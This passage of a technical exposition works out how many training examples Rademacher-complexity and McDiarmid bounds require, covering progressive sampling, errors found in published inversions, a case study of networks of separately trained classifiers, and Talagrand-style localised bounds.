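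### Do larger samples also suffice?

A sample size is of little use if the guarantee fails at some larger size. If the bound uses the true expected complexity, a guarantee that holds at one size also holds at every larger size, because the complexity never increases with n. The signed average of n losses equals the average, over the n ways of leaving out one example, of the signed averages of the remaining n − 1 losses. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so taking expectations shows that the complexity at sample size n is at most the complexity at n − 1.

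Suppose a formula gives a valid upper bound on R at one sample size, and the guarantee holds at that size. At every larger size, the true R is no greater and the confidence term is smaller, so the guarantee still holds, regardless of the formula's value there. We therefore only need to check that the formula is valid at the solution.

The VC formula is valid only for n ≥ d, and a numerical solver that ignores this condition can return a sample size that is far too small. For d = 100,000, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the correct solution is about 3.7 billion examples, but a solver that searches upwards from small n can stop at about 36,800. At that n, en/d is just above 1, so its logarithm is nearly zero and the formula gives a complexity close to zero. The true complexity can be much larger, because a class of this dimension can produce every pattern of labels on some set of 100,000 points.

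The argument does not apply to the empirical complexity of one growing sample, which can rise when an unusual example arrives. Suppose 10,000 inputs have length 1 and the next has length 100. The sum of the squared lengths doubles, and the bound on the empirical complexity of a linear class goes up by 41%.

### Growing the sample until a bound is met

A sample size fixed in advance must be large enough for the worst distribution our assumptions allow. Suppose the weight vectors in the running example still have length at most 1, but inputs may have length up to 100. Then C = 100, and we need 16.2 million examples to keep the deviation within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If nearly all inputs have length 1, a tiny fraction of that number would be enough, but we cannot know this before seeing data.

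Progressive sampling deals with this by collecting data in stages and computing a bound from the data after each stage. *Shortest Path Centrality and the APSP problem via VC-dimension and Rademacher Averages* (2019) recommends it when a tight bound on the sample size is hard to find in advance. The version below divides δ the same way as *SILVAN* (2021), an algorithm that estimates how many of a network's shortest paths pass through each node.

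1. Reserve δ/2 for a fallback size, computed from the worst-case bound, at which sampling ends in any case.
2. Give the i-th look at the data a failure probability of δᵢ = δ/2^(i+1). Over all looks these shares add up to δ/2.
3. At the i-th sample size nᵢ, compute 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S) + 3b√(ln(1/δᵢ)/(2nᵢ)), or an upper bound on it, and stop if the result is at most t.
4. Otherwise add fresh examples to the old ones and look again.

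With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once, so it does not matter which of them ends the sampling.

In the example, the fallback size is 16.3 million. A sensible first size is 10,785, the smallest at which the stopping condition could hold if the complexity were zero. Suppose every input we collect has length 1, so that the empirical complexity is at most 1/√n. The bound at the first size is then 0.069. Doubling the sample to 21,570 gives 0.051, which is slightly too large. Doubling again to 43,140 gives 0.037, so sampling stops at less than 0.3% of the fallback size.

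**The looks must share δ.** If each look has a 1% failure probability and we look five times, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is false can be close to 5%. When we stop depends on the data, so sampling may end at exactly the look whose bound is false. *ABRA* (Riondato and Upfal, 2016) applies progressive sampling to the same network problem as *SILVAN*. Its February 2016 version uses the full δ at every look, and its proof of correctness relies on theorems about a single sample of fixed size. This leaves a gap in the proof, but closing it takes only a slightly larger sample because the shares of δ enter the bound only through a logarithm.

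Checking the stopping condition after every example requires more samples. We could assign the check at size n a failure probability of δ/(2n(n+1)), since these probabilities also add up to δ/2. But the logarithm then grows with n, and sampling in the example would continue until n is about 69,000. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, with a separate failure probability for every n. The proof bounds the time until sampling stops by restricting to the event that all the bounds hold for every n simultaneously, then finding a threshold beyond which the stopping condition is always met on that event.

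**The schedule.** Doubling requires few looks and, when the bound falls steadily, ends at less than twice the size that would have been enough. *Adaptive Sequential SAA for Solving Two-stage Stochastic Linear Programs* (2020) proves, for a related problem in optimisation, that growing the sample by a constant factor at each step gives a better rate than growing it as any power of the number of steps. Riondato and Upfal instead choose the next size from the data. They assume that the complexity will be no larger than at the current look, and solve the stopping condition for n. In the example, the second size is then 31,830, and sampling stops there. Assuming that the complexity falls as 1/√n would give 22,408. They call their choice a heuristic because the new sample may be more complex than the old one. A wrong guess only wastes time, since the complexity is recomputed at the next look.

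The idea goes back to *Mining Frequent Itemsets through Progressive Sampling with Rademacher Averages* (Riondato and Upfal, 2015), which looks for sets of products that often occur together in a large database of purchases. According to the Brown slides, the method was faster than both an exact search of the database and a single sample whose size comes from the VC dimension. In more than 10,000 runs the output always met the accuracy target, and the largest errors were a tenth of what the bound allowed, so the method still sampled far more than it needed. *MCRapper* attributes excessively large bounds in this work to Massart's lemma, which considers the worst case, and computes the Monte Carlo complexity instead.

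### Errors in the inversion

The most tempting mistake is to treat the complexity as a fixed number. Solving the success probability for n with R held constant gives

n = b² ln(1/δ) / (2(t − 2R)²)

This formula is correct only if R is the complexity at the sample size the formula gives. In the running example, the right answer is 4,949. If we insert R = 0.02, the value at 2,500 examples, the formula gives 23,026. If we insert R = 0.01, the value at 10,000 examples, it gives 2,559, which is far too few. The complexity at 2,559 examples is nearly 0.02, and the guaranteed probability of success is only 0.43.

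Repeating the calculation with the updated complexity does not converge here. Starting from 2,500, the formula gives 23,026, then about 1,700, then more than a million, because each error produces a larger error in the opposite direction. The iteration for the VC bound converges because it keeps the complexity's 1/√n factor on the left-hand side, where it becomes part of n, and leaves only the slowly changing logarithm on the right.

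**A wrong sign.** Kamp, Missura and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Parallelisation for Machine Learning*, train models on separate parts of a data set and combine them. Their analysis needs a formula for the sample size of the underlying learning method, and Lemma 12 in their appendix supplies one for a class with Rademacher complexity ρ. With δ for the failure probability, it is

n = log₂(1/δ) / (2(ε + 2ρ)²)

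The proof starts from ε = 2ρ + √(log₂(1/δ)/(2n)). Subtracting 2ρ from both sides leaves ε − 2ρ, so the plus sign in the lemma should be a minus, and the lemma also needs the condition ε > 2ρ. With the plus sign, a richer class would need fewer examples, which can't be right. Substituting the printed n into the starting equation gives an error of ε + 4ρ instead of ε. For ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, with natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 285 examples and the corrected one gives 23,026.

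Correcting the sign does not fully repair the lemma. It still holds ρ fixed while n varies, and it treats a bound on the one-sided deviation as a bound on the excess risk, omitting the term for g. It also uses a base-2 logarithm where the tail bound has a natural one, which is harmless but raises the sample count by 44%.

The preceding lemma, for classes of finite VC dimension, has a similar fault. The starting inequality contains the number of label patterns the class can produce on n points, but Kamp and colleagues drop this number when they solve for n. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, their proof gives about 7,600 examples. Keeping the number of patterns and solving by iteration gives about 181,000.

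These slips do not appear to invalidate the paper's main theorem, which only requires a sample size of the form (α + β log₂(1/δ))^k, where α and β may depend on ε. The simplified bound (8C² + b² ln(1/δ))/t² has this form with k = 1, and so does the closed form for VC dimension.

The one-sided and two-sided bounds have different constants, and mixing them can make the sample size too small. For example, taking the allowed deviation from the doubled two-sided argument but the confidence term from the one-sided bound gives 4,949 examples, at which the two-sided guarantee holds with probability 98%, not 99%. A 99% guarantee requires the 5,264 examples above.

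The errors are larger when the complexity is computed from the data. The Brown slides state that D₊ exceeds 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S) + 2s with probability at most 2 exp(−2ns²/b²). Their proof uses the same two inequalities as the earlier bound, which has the factor 3, so 2s should be 3s. If the empirical complexity is 1/√n, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives a sample size of about 11,000 with 2s and about 19,000 with 3s.

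In *ABRA* the missing factor affects the complexity itself. The stopping condition multiplies the empirical complexity by 1/(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1/2 and goes to zero as the complexity grows large compared with 1/n. The factor then approaches 1, although symmetrisation requires 2. The bound fails, for example, when F contains every function with values 0 and 1 on a huge finite set. The function that is 1 exactly on the sampled points has a sample average of 1 and a true average near 0, so the deviation is close to 1. The empirical complexity is 1/2, and for a million draws and δ = 0.01 the bound is about 0.504. A likely explanation is that the original theorem defines the complexity with 2/n, as Bartlett and Mendelson do, while Riondato and Upfal define it with 1/n.

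When a guarantee concerns a group within the data, n must be the size of that group, not of the whole sample. *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer and must keep the error within each of two classes below a limit. In its theorem, the uncertainty about each class's error depends on the number of examples from that class. Only the uncertainty about how often the classifier abstains depends on the total number of examples, because abstention is measured across both classes.

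Suppose we keep the constants of the running example and need a deviation of at most 0.05 within a class that makes up 5% of the data. A sample of 4,949 examples contains about 247 from this class, which gives a bound of 0.22 on the deviation within it. We need 4,949 examples from the class, and a sample of about 99,000 contains that many on average. Because the number from the class is random, a sample of 100,000 still has a nearly 25% chance of containing too few. With 103,000, the chance is about 0.2%.

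Weights can increase the required sample size further. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators say only whether the correct one of k labels is in a random set of m labels. The risk is m times the average loss after a "yes" minus m − 1 times the average loss after a "no", where the loss is averaged over the labels in the set. A fraction m/k of the answers is "yes". We can bound the deviation of each average separately, multiply each bound by its weight and add the results. If both groups have the same constants and their expected sizes, then with ten labels this requires about 31 times as many samples as the closed form gives for ordinary labels when the sets have two labels, and about 600 times as many when they have eight. With sets of eight, the "no" answers are only a fifth of the data, but they have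 a weight of 7 and contribute almost two thirds of the total deviation.

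## A complete case: a network of separately trained classifiers

The calculations so far had a single learner and a chosen excess risk. In social machine learning, the method of Bordignon and colleagues, several classifiers train separately, and success is defined by their combined output. The sample size still comes from symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality, but the difficulty of the classification problem determines the allowed deviation. The published approximation of that deviation is four times too large, so the computed sample size is about sixteen times too small.

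### How the network decides

The network has K agents that observe the same scene in different ways. One may receive colour video of a street and another infrared images. Agent k has nₖ labelled examples (x, y), where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It trains a function fₖ whose output is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated probability of class +1 to that of class −1, so a positive output favours +1. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y fₖ(x))), over these examples.

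After training, the agents receive a stream of unlabelled observations that all belong to one class, and they have to find out which. Each agent keeps a running score. In every round it adds its output for the new observation, minus its average output μ̂ₖ over its training examples, and then takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' scores:

λₖ(i) = Σⱼ aⱼₖ ( λⱼ(i−1) + fⱼ(xⱼ(i)) − μ̂ⱼ )

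Here aⱼₖ is the weight that agent k gives to agent j, and the sign of λₖ(i) is agent k's decision after i rounds. The agents exchange only scores, not raw data.

Subtracting μ̂ⱼ removes a bias towards one class. Suppose an agent's output averages 3 under class +1 and 1 under class −1. Without the subtraction, its score would rise under both classes, and it would always decide for +1. The average over a balanced training sample is about 2, so the centred outputs average about +1 and −1.

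As the rounds continue, every agent's score divided by the number of rounds converges to the same number, a weighted average over the whole network. The **centrality weights** πₖ in this average are positive, add up to 1 and satisfy πⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ πₖ. They measure each agent's long-run influence. For example, if agent 1 gives weight 0.9 to its own score and 0.1 to agent 2's, while agent 2 weights both scores equally, the centrality weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The weights exist if a chain of neighbours leads from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives its own score some weight.

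### The condition for consistent learning

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the network's mean outputs under the two classes, averaged over the agents with the centrality weights, and let μ̂ be the same weighted average of the training means. Learning is consistent if

μ₋ < μ̂ < μ₊

The scores then drift upwards without limit when the true class is +1 and downwards without limit when it is −1, so every agent eventually settles on the right label. P_c denotes the probability of consistent learning.

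An individual agent may violate the condition. Suppose two agents have equal weight. The first has centred means of +2 and −2, and the second has learned the labels reversed, with means of −0.5 and +0.5. The network's means are +0.75 and −0.75, so both agents reach the right answer.

The bound on P_c depends on four properties of the network. The first is the output bound β, the largest absolute value that any function in the agents' classes can produce. The second is the target risk R₀, the centrality-weighted average of the lowest logistic risk in each agent's class. R₀ must be below ln 2, or 0.693, which is the risk of a function that always outputs 0 and so favors neither label.

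A single good agent can bring the target risk below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, but only slightly if the other agents are uninformative. For example, if nine agents are weighted equally, and eight are uninformative while one has a risk of 0.1, then R₀ = 0.627.

The imbalance penalty α accounts for unequal training sets. With n for the size of the largest one,

α = Σₖ πₖ n/nₖ

which is 1 if all agents have equally many examples. If eight of nine equally weighted agents have 1,000 examples and the ninth has 100, α is 2. Finally, the network complexity ρ is the weighted average of the agents' Rademacher complexities, in the version with absolute values. It measures the complexity of the outputs, not of the losses.

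### Two ways to fail

Let m be the midpoint between μ₊ and μ₋, and let h be half the distance between them. The condition for consistent learning is then |μ̂ − m| < h. For any d > 0, this condition holds if the training mean μ̂ is less than d from the midpoint and h is greater than d. It can therefore fail only if the training mean is at least d from the midpoint or the classes are so poorly separated that h ≤ d.

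For functions fixed in advance, the training mean would have expectation m, because the two classes are equally common in training. But the functions depend on the training data, so Bordignon and colleagues bound the largest gap between training mean and midpoint over all functions the agents could have chosen. McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation give

P( |μ̂ − m| ≥ d ) ≤ exp( −n(d − 4ρ)² / (2α²β²) ), provided that d > 4ρ

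The agents may hold different parts of the same images, so their examples can depend on each other. The proof therefore treats the j-th examples of all agents as one random item. Replacing that item changes the network's training mean by at most 2αβ/n, so n in the theorem is the size of one agent's training set, not the total number of examples in the network.

The second event is about separation, while training controls only the risk. Jensen's inequality connects them. The average of y f(x), taken over the network, is exactly h. Since the logistic loss is convex, the network's risk is at least ln(1 + e^(−h)). A separation of h ≤ d therefore forces the trained functions to have a risk of at least ln(1 + e^(−d)), and their excess over R₀ is at most twice the two-sided worst-case deviation of the risk. Hence

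P( h ≤ d ) ≤ exp( −n( (ln(1 + e^(−d)) − R₀)/2 − 4ρ )² / (2α²β²) )

again provided that the expression inside the square is positive. The 4 comes from symmetrisation and from contraction with absolute values, applied to the logistic loss minus ln 2 so that it is zero at output zero.

### The free parameter and the two theorems

A larger d makes the first event less likely, but it weakens the bound on the second. The best compromise makes the two bounds equal, which happens when

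ln(1 + e^(−d)) = R₀ + 2d

With y = e^d, this becomes the cubic equation

exp(R₀) y³ − y − 1 = 0

It has one real solution, which is greater than 1 whenever R₀ is below ln 2. Write η for d/4, or one quarter of ln y. Adding the two failure probabilities gives Theorem 1:

P_c ≥ 1 − 2 exp( −8n(η − ρ)² / (α²β²) ), provided that ρ < η

η is an upper limit on the network complexity. An easy problem has a low target risk R₀, which makes η high and allows richer function classes. As R₀ approaches ln 2, η falls to zero.

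To obtain a sample size, suppose that agent k's complexity is at most Cₖ/√nₖ. The network complexity is then at most C/√n, where C is the weighted average of Cₖ√(n/nₖ). Requiring a failure probability of at most δ and writing z = η√n leads to a quadratic equation for the boundary:

z² − 2Cz + C² − α²β² ln(2/δ)/8 = 0

Its larger root gives Theorem 2:

n > ( ( C + αβ√(ln(2/δ)/8) ) / η )²

This has the same form as the closed formula for a single learner. With R₀ = 0.3, α = 1, β = 3, C = 3 and δ = 0.01, the cubic has the solution y = 1.1718, so η = 0.0396. The numerator is 3 + 2.441 = 5.441, and each agent needs about 18,850 training examples. Complexity alone requires 5,731 of them, and below that number the theorem gives no guarantee.

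The proof refers to "the positive solution" of the quadratic, but in this example both roots are positive. The smaller root corresponds to 199 examples, where C/√n is 0.21, far above the ceiling η. Squaring introduced this root, which doesn't solve the original equation.

The output bound β limits how low the target risk can be. Since no output exceeds β, the risk cannot be lower than ln(1 + e^(−β)), which is 0.049 for β = 3 and 0.313 for β = 1. A smaller β reduces the numerator but can also raise R₀ and lower the ceiling. Bordignon and colleagues also give a version in which each agent k has its own bound βₖ, and the average of αₖβₖ replaces αβ, where αₖ = n/nₖ. This helps when one agent has much larger outputs than the rest.

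With the eight uninformative agents from the earlier example, R₀ = 0.627 and η is only 0.0066, so the requirement rises to about 680,000 examples per agent. Under the theorem, one good agent can be enough for the network to succeed, but the agents need more examples because averaging leaves only a small separation.

### The printed constant

Solving a cubic is inconvenient, so Theorem 1 comes with an approximation:

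η ≈ 0.2812 (1 − R₀/ln 2)

At zero target risk the cubic is y³ − y − 1 = 0, with the solution y = 1.3247. Its logarithm is 0.2812, and a quarter of that is 0.0703. The approximation omits the factor of 1/4. The error is visible in the appendix, which gives the constant as four times the value of η at zero risk, so at R₀ = 0 the formula sets η equal to 4η.

The error matters because the sample size depends on the square of η. The table uses α = 1, β = 3, C = 3 and δ = 0.01.

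| Target risk | Exact η | Examples per agent | Printed η | Examples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0600 | 8,220 | 0.2406 | 511 |
| 0.3 | 0.0396 | 18,850 | 0.1595 | 1,160 |
| 0.5 | 0.0194 | 78,750 | 0.0784 | 4,820 |

With 1,160 examples, C/√n is 0.088, more than twice the true ceiling of 0.0396, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the printed formula gives one of 99%. The theorem is unaffected because it is stated in terms of the exact expression, but anyone who plans a sample with the approximation will collect far too little data.

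Hu and colleagues, who later extended the theorem to other losses, provide an independent check. They replace the loss by its tangent at output zero before solving for d. For the logistic loss, which has slope −1/2 there, their approximation works out to

η ≈ (ln 2 − R₀)/10

At zero risk this is 0.0693, close to 0.0703 and far from 0.2812. It is also the better formula for planning. Because the loss is convex, its tangent lies below it, so the approximation never exceeds the exact value. In the example it gives 19,160 examples, 1.6% more than necessary. The printed line, with its constant corrected to 0.0703, gives 18,620, which is slightly too few.

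### The constant of a neural network

The example simply assumed C = 3. For a neural network with q layers, not counting the input, Bordignon and colleagues derive the constant

C = 4 (2AL)^(q−1) A X √(ln(2p))

where p is the number of inputs, X the largest absolute value of an input, L the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and A a bound on the norm of each layer. A footnote defines this norm as the largest column sum of absolute weights. The proof needs the sum of the weights entering any one unit, which is a row sum in their notation. The distinction matters, because a column sum of 1 allows a unit with 64 inputs to have incoming weights that add up to 64.

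In the experiments on images of handwritten digits, each agent sees about 90 pixels and has a network with one hidden layer, so q = 2. If A, L and X are all 1, then C is 18.2. Even at zero target risk, the complexity term alone requires (18.2/0.0703)², or more than 67,000, examples per agent. Each additional layer doubles C and so quadruples the required number of examples.

This network also cannot reach zero target risk. Its activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, so no hidden unit exceeds tanh(1) = 0.76. The two outputs therefore differ by at most 1.52, and the logistic risk is at least 0.197. With this risk and β = 1.52, the full requirement for 99% confidence is about 151,000 examples per agent. MNIST, the standard training set of these digits, contains 60,000 images, of which about 12,700 show a zero or a one.

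### Smaller constants from the same argument

Much of this number comes from steps that the earlier sections showed how to tighten. In the first bound, we can replace 4ρ with 2ρ, because the training mean uses outputs, not losses, so its deviation needs no contraction. In the second bound, we can replace twice the two-sided deviation with the one-sided deviation D₊ plus the sampling error of the best functions in the classes. The mean of this sum is at most 2ρ, because contraction without absolute values has no extra factor of 2.

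The range of the loss helps as well. The logistic loss at output −β exceeds the loss at +β by exactly β, while the published proof allows for a difference of 2β. Replacing one item therefore changes the sum by at most 2αβ/n, even though the sum contains two sampling errors. The two bounds become

exp( −n(d − 2ρ)² / (2α²β²) ) and exp( −n(ln(1 + e^(−d)) − R₀ − 2ρ)² / (2α²β²) )

They are equal when exp(R₀) y² − y − 1 = 0, again with y = e^d. This is a quadratic equation, so nobody has to approximate its solution:

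d = ln( (1 + √(1 + 4 exp(R₀))) / (2 exp(R₀)) )

n ≥ ( ( 2C + αβ√(2 ln(2/δ)) ) / d )²

In the example with R₀ = 0.3, d is 0.268 and the required sample size falls from 18,850 to about 3,460. The misprinted formula gives 1,160, which is still too few for even this bound to provide a guarantee.

The network constant C can also be reduced. The hyperbolic tangent is odd and the norm limits allow every weight to change sign, so the classes are closed under negation and each layer no longer needs the factor of 2 from contraction. Massart's lemma also gives the first layer a factor of √2 instead of 2. For the digit network, these changes reduce C from 18.2 to 6.4. Together with the new bounds, this reduces the requirement from 151,000 to about 2,750 examples per agent, assuming the target risk is as low as the output bound allows.

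For unequal training sets, the penalty α is harsher than necessary. The proof allows every one of the n random items to affect all agents, although an agent with 100 examples has no part in the items from 101 onwards. Keeping track of this replaces α²/n in the exponents by

Σₖ Σⱼ πₖπⱼ / max(nₖ, nⱼ)

When eight agents have 1,000 examples each and the ninth has 100, the expression falls from 0.0040 to 0.0011, as if α were 1.05 instead of 2. The small training set still raises C because the ninth agent's complexity remains high.

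### Experiments with handwritten digits

Bordignon and colleagues tested the method on distinguishing images of zeros from images of ones. They divided each image into a three-by-three grid and assigned one patch to each of nine agents. Agents 1 and 9 receive opposite corners, which contain little or nothing of the digit. Each agent trained a classifier with 64 hidden units, making 30 passes through a balanced set of 200 labelled images.

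During prediction, the digit changed after every 1,000 observations. The standard scores accumulate all past evidence, so they would adjust very slowly. The agents therefore used an adaptive version that multiplies the old score by 0.99 in each round before adding new evidence. Despite its nearly empty patch, Agent 1 identified the digit correctly except for short periods after each change. AdaBoost, used for comparison, trains classifiers one after another and combines their votes with weights based on training accuracy. It classified each image separately and made mistakes throughout.

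A second, harder set-up used 10 hidden units and only 40 training images per agent. The error probabilities were estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. On the first observation AdaBoost was more accurate, because it combined all nine votes centrally while agent 1 had received information only from its neighbours. From about the fourth observation agent 1 was more accurate, and in the version without forgetting its error continued to fall.

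In a separate test with simulated data, only one of four agents received observations that differed between the classes. The scores still grew steadily in the right direction at every training size tried. Another test applied the method to all ten digits, with 1,000 images per agent, but the theorems cover only two classes.

None of these experiments tests the bound. Estimating P_c would require drawing many independent training sets, training the whole network on each, and counting how often μ̂ lies between the two class means. The first digit experiment repeated training five times, but only to average the training curves. The 1,000 runs in the second estimate the probability of a wrong decision after a given number of observations, not P_c. At 40 or 200 examples the theorem guarantees nothing for these networks, so their good performance neither confirms nor contradicts it.

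### Other losses, a margin and finitely many observations

Theorem 1 guarantees correct decisions only as the number of unlabelled observations in the stream goes to infinity. Hu and colleagues ask how many observations are enough. They also allow any convex, L-Lipschitz loss that never increases as the product of label and output grows and has a negative slope at zero.

Only the equation for d changes with the loss. If φ(u) is the loss when the product of label and output is u, the balance between the two failure events becomes

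φ(d) = R₀ + 2Ld

For the hinge loss, this gives η = (1 − R₀)/12 exactly, because the loss is a straight line in the relevant range. The exponential loss e^(−u) is Lipschitz only because the outputs are bounded, and its Lipschitz constant is L = e^β. At β = 3, L is about 20 and η cannot exceed 0.0061. The proof method is therefore much less favourable to boosting-style losses, regardless of how well they work in practice.

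To handle finitely many observations, Hu and colleagues require a decision margin. The training mean must lie between the class means and be more than a distance κ from each of them. Larger values of κ are harder to guarantee, because the balance shifts to φ(d) = R₀ + 2L(d − κ), and η becomes (d − κ)/4. In return, each observation moves the scores further on average. If training achieves the margin, the probability that an agent decides wrongly after S observations is at most

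exp( −(κS − T)² / (2β²S) ), provided that S ≥ T/κ

where T = 8β ln K/(1 − s). Here s, a number between 0 and 1, is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights aⱼₖ. It is small if information spreads quickly through the network. The term T pays for the early rounds, when an agent's score still reflects mainly its own neighbourhood.

Labelled and unlabelled data can therefore replace each other to some extent. For example, suppose a network has nine agents, s = 0.5 and the earlier values R₀ = 0.3, α = 1, β = 3 and C = 3, with a failure probability of 1% each for training and prediction. A margin of 0.1 requires about 24,100 training examples per agent and 10,290 unlabelled observations. With a margin of 0.5, the figures are 87,700 and 689. The smaller margin is preferable if labels are expensive and unlabelled observations arrive quickly, and the larger one if decisions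 are urgent.

Their Corollary 1 does not give these training sizes directly. It states the requirement as

n ≥ α²β² ln(2/δ) / ( 8(η − ρ)² )

and leaves ρ inside the formula as if it were a fixed number, the mistake described in the previous section. Suppose that we set the margin to zero and insert ρ = 0.015, its value at 40,000 examples. The formula then gives about 9,830. At that size the complexity is really 0.030, and the theorem guarantees consistent training with a probability of only 7%. Substituting C/√n before solving, as in Theorem 2, gives the correct 18,850.

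Hu and colleagues tested the method on FashionMNIST, which contains small images of clothing, and on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. For most training sizes they drew 200 different training sets, which comes closer to studying P_c than the digit experiments did. However, they report the average margin rather than the share of training sets that achieve a given margin. The average margin generally grew with the number of examples and was much larger for telling T-shirts from trousers than for telling cats from dogs. With T-shirts and trousers, the network was more accurate than AdaBoost once it had more than two observations, although the bound on the prediction error requires hundreds or thousands.

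### Imperfect training and a single test observation

Both sets of theorems assume that every agent finds the exact minimum of its empirical risk. *Test-Time Collaborative Classification over Multi-Agent Networks* (Hu, Kayaalp and Sayed, 2026) removes this assumption. If agent k's empirical risk is within εₖ of the minimum, the same bound holds with the weighted average of the εₖ added to R₀. In this section's example, a weighted average of 0.05 raises the effective target risk from 0.3 to 0.35 and the number of examples required from 18,850 to about 24,800. If R₀ plus the weighted average reaches ln 2, no sample size is enough.

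The paper also compares separate training with training a central learner on the same total number of examples. When all agents face the same kind of data, the central learner has the better guarantee. By Theorem 2, nine agents with the constants above need 18,850 examples each, about 170,000 in total, while a central learner with the same constants needs 18,850 altogether.

Part of this difference comes from allowing the agents' examples to depend on each other. If they are independent, we can treat each agent's examples as separate items in McDiarmid's inequality, which divides the confidence term by √9 for nine equally weighted agents. The requirement falls to about 9,260 examples per agent, or 83,000 in total. The complexity term does not shrink, because each agent still selects its own function from its own data. Both figures compare guarantees, so they do not show that a central learner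 would need so much less data.

At prediction time, the setting differs from the earlier papers. Each agent receives one observation, for example its own view of an object, and no stream follows. The agents average their scores over several rounds of communication, which spreads the existing evidence but adds none. If training has achieved a margin κ, the probability of a wrong decision after enough rounds is at most

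exp( −κ² / (2τβ² Σₖ πₖ²) )

where τ is 1 if the agents' observations are independent given the class, and larger if they overlap. With nine equally weighted agents, β = 3, κ = 0.5 and τ = 1, this bound is 0.88, worse than a coin toss. More training data can increase the margin but cannot replace the missing observations. With β = 3, the margin would have to exceed 2.14 to bring the bound below 10%.

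A further theorem in the paper avoids the margin condition and bounds the error of the combined classifier from its performance on the training data. It requires all agents to hold views of the same labelled examples. The error is at most the average of a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows from 0 to γ, plus

4ρ/γ + (4β/(γ√n)) (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

This bound holds regardless of how well the optimiser worked. With n = 18,850, γ = 1 and the constants above, the added terms total 0.44, so the guarantee is informative only if the outputs are large enough to permit a γ above 1.

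Hu and colleagues again divided images of cats and dogs among nine agents. In a second task, they gave twelve agents different views of three-dimensional models of dressers and nightstands. Collaboration reduced the error on the cats and dogs at every training set size, but a method that trained the agents jointly had even lower error. In the furniture task, where training sets were small, some agents were more accurate alone than in the network.

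According to the paper, subtracting the training mean increases the margin only if that mean is closer than zero is to the midpoint between the class means. For cats and dogs, the error was similar with and without the subtraction, which suggests that the trained outputs had little bias to remove.

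## Smaller samples when variance or error is low

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range b of the losses, so its bound on how far the sample average strays from the expected loss is the same whether the losses vary over the whole range or are nearly always zero. The 0–1 loss of a classifier that is wrong on 1% of cases has range 1 but a variance of only about 0.01. Its average over 5,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.0014, compared with 0.0071 for a classifier that is wrong half the time.

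Talagrand's inequality uses the variance to reduce this allowance but leaves the complexity term unchanged, so on its own it saves only a moderate number of examples. Localisation can save far more because it measures complexity only on the functions that the learner might still return. Under certain conditions, it reduces the required sample size from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the target excess risk.

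### Talagrand's inequality in Bousquet's form

Talagrand proved his inequality for suprema in the 1990s. According to *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (2007), Massart obtained the first explicit constants, and Bousquet, Klein and Rio later refined them. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, use Bousquet's version. For the one-sided worst-case deviation it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

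D₊ ≤ E D₊ + √( 2 ln(1/δ) (σ² + 2b E D₊) / n ) + b ln(1/δ) / (3n)

Here E D₊ is the mean of the deviation, b is the range, and σ² is the largest loss variance of any function in F. The term 2b E D₊ is needed because different functions can attain the supremum on different samples, so D₊ can fluctuate more than the average loss of any single function. The last term accounts for rare large losses.

We can see the gain over McDiarmid's inequality in the exponential moment, which *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (2014) gives for Bousquet's version. For losses of range 1, let Z = nD₊ and v = n(σ² + 2E D₊). Then for every λ ≥ 0

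E exp( λ(Z − E Z) ) ≤ exp( v(e^λ − λ − 1) )

For small λ, the exponent on the right is about vλ²/2. The corresponding exponent in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality is nλ²/8, so v replaces n/4, the largest possible variance of a sum of n independent losses with range 1. *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation* (2016) describes Bousquet's constants as optimal for upward deviations, the only kind that matters for this guarantee.

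Suppose n = 5,000, δ = 0.01, b = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and the mean deviation equals the running example's bound, 2/√n ≈ 0.028. The square-root term is then 0.0110 and the last term is 0.0003, so the allowance is about 0.011, compared with 0.021 from McDiarmid's inequality.

The total deviation falls by less, from 0.050 to 0.040, because it still includes the mean of 0.028. The mean also limits the gain under the square root, where it contributes 0.056 and the variance only 0.01. Even if the variance were zero, the allowance would be more than 0.010. For an allowed deviation of 0.05, the required sample size falls from 4,949 to 3,322. It can't fall below the 1,600 that the complexity term alone requires.

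The condition on σ² is also hard to meet because it applies to every function in the class. One function that is wrong half the time raises σ² to 0.25, and Bousquet's allowance is then 0.024, which is larger than McDiarmid's. At this sample size, the two allowances are equal when σ² is about 0.19. Bartlett and colleagues likewise note that the inequality isn't useful for the full class when there is only a trivial bound on the variance. It is useful for subsets of the class that exclude high-variance functions.

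### Shrinking the class when the fit is perfect

Koltchinskii and Panchenko work out this idea for noiseless labels given by a function in F. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the learner returns a function f̂ that fits every training example. Since f̂ has zero training error, its risk is at most r₁, the two-sided worst-case deviation over F. So f̂ belongs to the subset of functions in F with risk at most r₁, and its risk is also at most r₂, the worst-case deviation over that subset. Repeating the argument gives a non-increasing sequence of bounds on the risk of f̂.

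The allowance for an unlucky sample shrinks as the subset does. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so its variance is at most its mean. Every loss in the subset with risk at most r therefore has variance at most r.

This sequence depends on the unknown distribution, so Koltchinskii and Panchenko replace it with one that the learner can compute. Draw random signs once, and let S(r) be the largest absolute signed average of the losses over the functions with empirical risk at most r. Start at r₀ = 1 and calculate

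rₖ₊₁ = K₁ S(2rₖ) + K₂ √(rₖu) + K₃ u

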